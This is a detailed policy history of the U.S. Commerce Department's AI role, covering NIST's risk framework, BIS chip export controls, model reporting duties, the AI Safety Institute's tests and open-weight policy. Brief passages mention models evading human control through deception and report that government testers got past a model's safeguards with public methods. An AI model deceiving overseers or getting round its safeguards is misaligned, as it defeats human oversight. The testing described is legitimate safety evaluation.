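# The U.S. Department of Commerce in AI policy

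## The department's bureaus, legal powers and first AI measures, to October 2023

The United States Department of Commerce is the cabinet department for trade, economic statistics and technical standards. It runs the census and the weather service and has had its present name since 1913. Its AI work began in offices that already worked on measurement, controlled exports or advised on telecommunications. This work grew to include testing the most advanced AI models and licensing foreign sales of the chips that train them. Most of that growth took place under two secretaries, Gina Raimondo from March 2021 to January 2025 and Howard Lutnick from February 2025.

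Three bureaus do most of the department's AI work, and their power over companies differs sharply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets measurement methods and publishes technical standards and guidance, which companies can follow or ignore. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Its main AI project before October 2023 was a public consultation, opened that April, on how audits and certifications might make AI systems accountable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control what goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. A wilful breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

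Within the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) holds the power to compel, and that power mostly covers foreign trade. In 2023 a company that trained a model in Virginia and sold it to American customers needed no permission from BIS, and no federal statute gave any other agency a general power to approve AI models. The department also subsidizes chip factories in the United States under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which appropriated more than $52 billion for the semiconductor industry.

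### A voluntary framework for AI risk

Congress gave NIST its largest AI task before 2023 in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which gave the agency two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. The Act was part of the annual defense authorization law, which took effect in January 2021. It also created a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and required the secretary of Commerce to set up an expert advisory committee. NIST held three workshops, took comments on a concept paper and two drafts, and released version 1.0 of the framework on 26 January 2023.

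Adoption is voluntary because Congress specified this in the Act and because NIST would have no means of enforcing a requirement. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its consequences, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, subject to existing law. It sets no pass mark, partly because it covers every sector and every kind of AI system.

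The core of the framework is a list of outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST mentions hiring as one setting for which an organisation might write its own version. Suppose, for example, that a retail chain wants to buy software that scores job applications and forwards the best ones to a recruiter.

The Govern function starts before the purchase and continues after it. To meet the outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chain would inventory its AI systems, identify the employment and privacy laws that apply, and name the people responsible for the tool. Its executives would take responsibility for the decision to use it. Because the software comes from a vendor, the chain would also need a policy on third-party risk and a plan in case the vendor's system fails.

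Map means describing the tool in its setting. The chain would record what the tool is for, which jobs it will screen, who sees the score, and whether a recruiter can overrule it. It would also write down the tool's known limits (for example, it may have learned from the files of past employees who were mostly men) and estimate the likelihood and size of each harm, including the harm to qualified people whom the software rejects. By the end of this stage, the chain should know enough for a first decision on whether to continue.

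Then the chain tests the tool under conditions close to real use. In a trial on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women, the software might forward 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates would be 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70. Federal employment guidelines in force in 2023, not NIST, treated a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination. Under the measure function, the chain evaluates fairness, accuracy, security and privacy, and documents the results. It should involve people who did not build the system and record any risk that it cannot measure.

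In the Manage function, the chain acts on the 0.70. NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The chain might have the vendor retrain the model, or return to human screening, since the framework has users consider alternatives that don't involve AI. If it goes ahead with the tool, it should monitor it, let applicants appeal, and be able to switch it off.

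Accepting the risk is one of the listed responses, though. The chain could carry out every step, record the gap between men and women, explain why it accepted the gap, and deploy the tool unchanged. The framework is still useful because a company that uses it seriously will find a problem like this hard to overlook. But NIST cannot require the test or act on the result, and any penalty would come from employment law.

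### Licences, foreign-made goods and the Entity List

Export controls require companies to get a licence before making certain shipments. A company looks up its item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and a set of destinations that require a licence. It must also check the buyer and the intended use, because either can create a licence requirement for an item that would otherwise not need one. If the shipment needs a licence, the company applies to BIS, and the chance of approval depends on the review policy for that item and country. Some policies make approval likely, while others set a "presumption of denial", under which BIS normally refuses.

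BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. In August 2022 it sent one to Nvidia, the American firm whose processors dominate AI training, covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China. BIS issued the general rule six weeks later.

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, beyond the reach of ordinary American export rules. The foreign direct product rule extends American regulations to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. For example, a Chinese firm might design an AI chip and send the design to a Taiwanese foundry whose production line includes machines built with American technology. If the finished chip is powerful enough to fall under the controls and the foundry knows it is going to China, the foundry needs an American licence,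 even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a version of this rule for advanced computing chips and another for parts destined for Chinese supercomputers. It also tightened the version that applies to companies on the Entity List.

The Entity List names organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. An organisation can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The department first acted against Chinese AI companies in October 2019, when, under Secretary Wilbur Ross, it listed SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, makers of face and speech recognition, over the surveillance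 of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In 2022, BIS applied the stricter foreign-product rule to 28 Chinese organisations, including these four.

Commerce publishes the list but shares control of it with other departments. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the End-User Review Committee makes the decisions. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Any member can propose a change, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding a name takes a majority vote, while removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous one. A department that loses a vote can appeal to a higher committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president.

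The voting rules make it much easier to add a company to the list than to remove one. They also limit Commerce's power as chair. When Treasury does not take part, State, Defense and Energy can together list a company over Commerce's objection, and Commerce cannot remove a company if any one of them refuses. The same rules appear in the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, which last checked it in August 2026.

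### The October 2022 chip controls

The Entity List restricts sales only to the parties it names, so a listed Chinese company can get around it by having a new company buy on its behalf. In October 2022 BIS began controlling the chips themselves, for every buyer in China. It cited China's use of advanced computing in nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and military planning, and its use of AI to surveil its citizens. It also said that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard for exporters to know where a chip would end up. Most licence applications would face a presumption of denial.

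The new entry on the control list, numbered 3A090, had two thresholds, and a chip fell under it only by meeting both:

- Processing power: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to reach 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gets there exactly.
- Interconnect speed: the chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips, memory aside, at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

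Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable across levels of precision. Hardware that handles 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits can often handle 600 trillion at 8 bits, and the product is 4,800 either way. The interconnect test also made sense, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Those chips spend much of their time exchanging intermediate results, so slow links leave fast processors idle.

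BIS moved faster than NIST, whose framework took two years of workshops and drafts. The chip entry took effect on 21 October, two weeks after BIS released the rule and seven weeks before public comments were due. In reply to complaints about the speed, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment.

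It is hard to tell how much of the policy was the department's own. BIS drafted the thresholds, with some advice from its industry committees, but the goal came at least partly from the White House. In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. BIS later described the speech as an example of the administration previewing its policy, and called the October controls consistent with it.

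Some commenters questioned whether the controls could work. One argued that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China, which American controls barely affect. BIS agreed that this was true of certain systems but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons need the most advanced chips. Another commenter said that the rule had already given Chinese materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gaps and asked the public for information about what those firms could make. This concession mattered because the controls rested on the premise that China could not make these items itself.

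### The A800 and the October 2023 revision

3A090 covered only chips that met both its processing-power and interconnect thresholds, so a chip could avoid the rule by falling below one of them. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a processing score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. Its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same processor with the interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still scored 4,992, but its slower interconnect put it outside 3A090, so selling it to an ordinary Chinese buyer was legal.

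A year later BIS rewrote the entry, saying it had learned that chips outside the controls could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revision dropped the interconnect transfer-rate test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted at the time. (In the preamble, BIS told one commenter that it was keeping this parameter, but the new text of 3A090 does not contain it.) Without that test, the A800 needed a licence because of its processing power alone.

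The new measure of processing power is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for the operation D = A × B + C. Neural networks consist largely of these multiply-and-add steps. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on a chip's datasheet. For the A100, the formula gives 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992 again. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Manufacturers also advertise a rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, and for the A100 this is twice as high. The formula uses the lower, dense rate.

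A threshold on TPP alone would have left another loophole, since a buyer could order a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced, non-planar transistors. The A100 measures about 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.0. If it were cut in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below the 4,800 threshold, but the density would still be about 6.0 because performance and area would shrink together.

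Under the 2023 text, a data-centre chip needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92. Sellers of these lower-tier chips could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a licence. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, were exempt from the entry if their TPP was below 4,800 and otherwise qualified for the notification route.

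Nvidia also designed its next chip for China, the H20, whose sales were later disputed, around these thresholds. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of about 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the lower tier's 2,400. Its die is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Covered in October 2022? | Covered in October 2023? |
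|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20's interconnect is faster than the A100's, but the old rule would have covered the chip only if its processing power had also reached 4,800. Neither version of the entry includes memory speed, although it has a large effect on how fast a chip can run a finished model. Chip designers can keep a chip just below any published threshold, and BIS can respond only by rewriting the rule, which took a year in this case.

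The revision also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. For most of the added countries, BIS would normally approve applications unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Chinese developers could still rent access to the same chips through a cloud provider, without any chip crossing a border. BIS did not regulate this in October 2023, but it asked for comments on whether cloud companies should have to verify their customers' identities. President Biden took up that question days later in Executive Order 14110.

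## AI safety testing and open-weight policy under Gina Raimondo, October 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do with the powers they already have, so each task it gave Commerce had to rest on an existing law or on companies' willingness to cooperate. The text in the Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the department these main tasks on AI:

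| Task | Bureau that took it on | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters report to the government | BIS | 90 days |
| Propose rules on foreign customers of American cloud providers | BIS | 90 to 180 days |
| Write guidelines for developing and testing advanced models, including a generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | 270 days |
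| Work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | NIST | 180 days |
| Report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content | NIST | 240 days |
| Consult the public on open-weight models and advise the president | NTIA | 270 days |

Most of this work was research and advice, and only the reporting duty and the cloud rules would bind companies. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when Raimondo left office.

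### Mandatory reports on the largest models

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

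Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will have such abilities, so the order also set provisional thresholds based on computing power. A developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

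The thresholds were very high for 2023, and the duty was aimed at models that companies had yet to build. Running at full speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would need just over a year to reach 10^26 operations. A cluster at the 10^20 threshold would need about 12 days, but building one would take about 320,000 A100s. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and said the lowest one was above "all or virtually all models in use".

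A developer had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But it did not need permission to train or release a model, and a bad test result did not require it to withhold the model.

BIS collected the first reports through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024. That September, it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarterly notice would cover the following six months, so a company planning to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September 2025 would have to tell BIS by 15 April. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would have to cover the topics in the order but "may not be limited to" them. For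 seven quarters after its last notice, the company would have to confirm that it had nothing new to report.

The proposal also left biological models to a separate survey, raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and no longer required the cluster to be in a single data centre. BIS estimated that compliance would take all companies combined about 5,000 working hours a year, which is little for firms of this size.

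Leading developers had already promised to share safety information voluntarily. Charlie Bullock pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that such promises let a company choose what to share and when. Under the proposed rule, BIS would choose the questions, and a company that refused to answer could face civil or criminal penalties.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can support that defence. BIS and its predecessors had mostly used it for one-off surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994. BIS now argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products, so the government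 needed to know who was developing the models, how reliable they were, and whether an adversary could steal or disable them.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Act was an emergency statute and that there was no emergency. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reports a similar criticism that the Act deals with present crises, while the order was meant to prevent future ones. Bullock replied that the Act is not limited to weapons production, since Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure. Bullock added that presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

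Bullock has the better argument on the wording of the statute. Still, reports with no end date were new, and a test for self-replication is not obviously information about industrial capacity. No court ruled on the question. The companies that would have to report had the clearest grounds to sue, but Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, did not object to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use the answers.

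BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but Section 705 remained in force, and a 2012 order still gave BIS authority under it. A later president could therefore reinstate the reporting requirement without Congress. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still described federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary".

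### The US AI Safety Institute

Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November 2023, as governments and AI companies met in Britain for the first international AI safety summit. The institute was part of NIST and, like NIST, had no regulatory power. It had no statute of its own. Executive Order 14110 did not mention it either, so revoking the order did not abolish it.

In February 2024 Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on President Biden's executive order on AI, as director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI). Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in April, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models. He had helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings of their answers at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested early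 versions of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. Congress gave AISI up to $10 million for 2024, while Britain had started its own AI Safety Institute with £100 million.

The British institute was also ahead in testing, which made it a useful partner. On 1 April 2024 Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding that committed each side to:

- develop a common approach to testing models
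- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model
- share information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models, along with technical research
- explore exchanges of staff.

The memorandum gave neither government any power over a developer. Access to unreleased models depended on the companies' consent. In August 2024, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let AISI receive major new models before and after public release, do joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements, which the companies did not have to accept.

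Raimondo's approach to safety at home was largely cooperative, in contrast to her use of export controls abroad. She argued that safety was good for business because people would adopt AI faster if they trusted it.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and its British counterpart published the results of their first joint test in November 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

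A second report, in December, covered o1, an OpenAI model that works through many intermediate steps before answering. This report did not cover safeguards, and it added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

| Test | Model tested | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 66% | 64% |
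| General reasoning (UK) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 47% | 35% |
| Public cybersecurity challenges (US) | o1 | 45% | 35% |

The machine-learning percentage measures how much faster or more accurate the model made another AI system, from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best improvement that humans had achieved. The cybersecurity percentage is the share of 40 challenges solved, so o1 solved 18 and the best comparison model 14. That margin is small, but o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. In biology and AI development, it performed about as well as the best of them.

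The most worrying result was that American testers got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. Other models of the time had the same weakness.

Both institutes called their findings preliminary. They had limited time and resources, and a model's score depends partly on the tools and instructions testers give it, so better methods might have revealed more ability. They warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether a model was safe to release. Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, and the scores now matter mainly as a record of how government testing began.

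### Could a body without power oversee AI companies?

Critics of AISI doubted that an institute with $10 million and no legal authority could oversee some of the world's richest companies. Its supporters replied that companies show more to an agency that cannot punish them. An engineer who tells a regulator about a flaw may be giving it evidence for a fine, but NIST can only help fix the flaw.

Commerce tried both compulsory reporting and voluntary agreements in the same year, which allows a rough comparison. BIS could compel answers from every developer above its threshold, but those answers described tests the companies had run themselves. The voluntary agreements gave AISI access to the models, so its staff could run their own tests. This greater access supports AISI's defenders. OpenAI's request for limits on BIS's use of its answers also suggests that companies worry about what an agency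 with legal powers might do with their information.

However, by January 2025 only two companies had announced agreements with AISI. Google, Meta and xAI had not, and AISI could not compel them to. The timing of the reports also supports the critics. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet four weeks before the published report showed that testers had got past its safeguards, and OpenAI released o1 about two weeks before the report on that model. The companies could see results before the public did, but AISI could not delay a release.

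AISI's lack of power also may not be why companies cooperated. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, BIS had already sent out one mandatory survey, and the order required it to keep collecting reports. The companies may have preferred to work with a friendly institute while stricter rules were still possible. AISI was a reasonable way for the government to learn how to test models with willing developers, but it could not oversee a developer who refused.

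AISI and NIST also published guidance that any developer could use. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) of July 2024 lists 12 risks, such as confident false statements and help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to address them. AISI's draft guidance on misuse (NIST AI 800-1) advised developers to estimate how people might misuse a model before building it and to release it only once they had the risk under control. AISI published a second draft in January 2025. In November 2024, AISI hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together nine countries and the European Union to work towards common testing methods.

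### Whether to restrict open-weight models

Pre-deployment testing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it. Open weights also let universities and small companies study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and let a hospital use a model without sending patient data to another company.

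Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to advise the president on this trade-off. NTIA opened a consultation in February 2024 and received 332 comments. Its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended against restrictions for the time being.

The argument rests on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what exists already. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

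1. The risk is greater with open weights than with a comparable model whose weights are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond the risk from those already released.

Releasing the weights of a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if users can trick a closed model into giving the same explanation or easily find it online. The same is true if an earlier open model already provides it, since restricting the new model would not remove the old one. NTIA concluded that no model of the time gave more help with biological weapons than the internet did. It added that knowledge may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

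The test depends on evidence that NTIA could not find. Researchers had mostly studied models that were already public, which reveals little about future models. They did not know how much harder it would be to misuse a future closed model than an open one, or how well safeguards worked. NTIA called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear. It also admitted that proof of a serious danger might come only after a developer had released the model.

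The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was a poor guide to which models to watch. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too small to meet it, yet it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. People were already making sexual images of children with models far below the size threshold.

NTIA therefore advised the government to monitor the risks. For each one, officials would choose warning signs, set the level at which to act, and prepare possible responses, up to a ban on releasing certain weights. The best warning would come from closed models, since open ones tend to match them months or years later. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". If officials found that a closed model could help an amateur make a weapon, they would have that long to act before an open model could do the same.

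Some groups that answered the consultation wanted a stricter policy. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) called on the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, and to get better at forecasting when such models would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, accepted that current models were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe, but was concerned about future ones. As MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) explains, nobody can reliably determine before training what a model will be able to do, or rule out unexpected abilities afterwards. In its full comment, MIRI (2024) concluded that developers should release weights only when they can be confident that doing so will not cause a catastrophe.

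NTIA and MIRI agreed on much of the evidence, but NTIA wanted evidence of marginal risk before the government restricted a model, while MIRI wanted developers to show that a model was safe before releasing it. A release is permanent, so waiting for proof of harm can mean acting too late, as NTIA had conceded. But MIRI's standard would be very hard to meet if nobody can rule out hidden abilities, and in practice it could stop all open releases above some level of capability. NTIA warned that restrictions would slow research, including safety research, and could drive investment abroad. Some commenters also thought the First Amendment might protect the publication of weights.

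Monitoring was a reasonable policy for the models of 2024 as long as someone carried it out, but NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to track many of these risks or respond to them. NTIA was relying partly on AISI's tests of closed models for early warning, and the BIS reports would have been another source.

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, released less than seven weeks earlier, on several tests of mathematics and programming. A U.S. restriction on releasing model weights would not have applied to DeepSeek, and NTIA had cautioned that the risks of open weights would persist if other countries did not adopt similar limits.

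## Chip export controls from December 2024 to December 2026

In December 2024, seven weeks before DeepSeek released R1, BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that supply AI processors with data. Its next rule covered exports to almost every country.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2023 controls left Chinese companies two ways to get advanced chips. They could use a front company in a country such as Malaysia to buy the chips and ship them to China, or rent chips in a foreign data centre. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close both routes by limiting how many chips most countries could import. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

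| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders free; larger ones under a national cap, unless the buyer had trusted status |
| Restricted | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

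BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power from its 2023 rule. Nvidia's H200, a chip central to later disputes, has a TPP of about 15,800. A country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Elon Musk's company xAI already had twice that number of similar chips in one data centre in Memphis. Small orders did not count towards the cap. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit for these orders at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H200s.

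Large cloud companies could avoid the caps by applying for trusted data-centre status, which came with security requirements. A company from a favoured country could get one authorization for data centres in most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in favoured countries and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company based in a middle-group country could apply for a national version of the status, which allowed up to about 320,000 chips over two years.

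The rule also controlled some model weights for the first time. Companies would need a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most countries if training had taken 10^26 operations or more, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Open-weight models were exempt. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can use it without paying to train it, so chip controls alone would not stop a rival from copying a finished model.

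*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, described the framework's goal as keeping advanced models from malicious actors while giving secure foreign buyers access to chips and models. The caps gave Washington bargaining power, because a government or company that wanted more chips would have to accept American security conditions.

Nvidia objected that the rule would waste America's technological lead and push customers towards other suppliers. The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the favoured group, although chips can move freely between all of them.

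Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement but took 18 months to issue one. Until then, sellers could still ship AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence.

The administration preferred to negotiate with individual governments. After President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, Commerce authorized G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Commerce also runs the American AI Exports Program, created in July 2025, under which groups of companies can seek federal support for selling chips, models and software abroad as a package.

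### Selling the H20 and H200 to China

In April 2025 Lutnick's department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2023 export-control thresholds. Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best chips.

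In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The deal's legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. The deal brought in little money because Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

President Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. BIS changed its policy in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a memory-speed limit. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

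- the sales will not delay orders from American customers
- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25%. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped directly to China from another country. An H200 therefore has to enter the United States first, where the government can charge an import tariff instead of an unconstitutional export tax.

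By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips requested by companies with Chinese ties, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department has linked to the Chinese military. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total about 13.9 billion TPP, more than 17 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap for Poland or India.

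An approval does not mean a sale took place, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The policy has not changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by then Lutnick's main critic in the cabinet, said that month that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". He disagreed with Lutnick about smuggling and remote access, not about whether China should be able to buy older chips.

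### Do chip sales keep China dependent?

The case for sales came largely from Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips serves national security by keeping China dependent and stopping it from developing its own alternatives. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips would have to rework much of it to run it on chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Each sale Huawei loses also leaves it with less money for research and fewer users to improve its software.

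This argument assumes that Nvidia's chips replace Chinese ones. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's chips add to China's total. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A year later, companies with Chinese ties were asking for more than 3.4 million chips from Nvidia and AMD. Huawei's output has probably grown since Kessler spoke, but the gap suggests that sales mostly gave Chinese developers more computing power.

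China's government has also resisted depending on American chips, discouraging purchases of the H20 and continuing to support domestic chipmakers. That dependence is useful to Washington only if the United States might one day cut off supply, and every cut gives China another reason to build its own chips.

DeepSeek produced a model close to America's best despite the controls, and opponents of the controls cite it in their case against them. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which were legal to sell in China until October 2023 because, like the A800, they had a slower interconnect. Its engineers found ways to work around the slow connections, so the original controls achieved less than BIS had hoped. But because DeepSeek used American chips, its results are little evidence of what a Chinese laboratory could do without them. DeepSeek's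 founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to chips, not money. Commerce's own testers at CAISI later found DeepSeek's models weaker than leading American ones.

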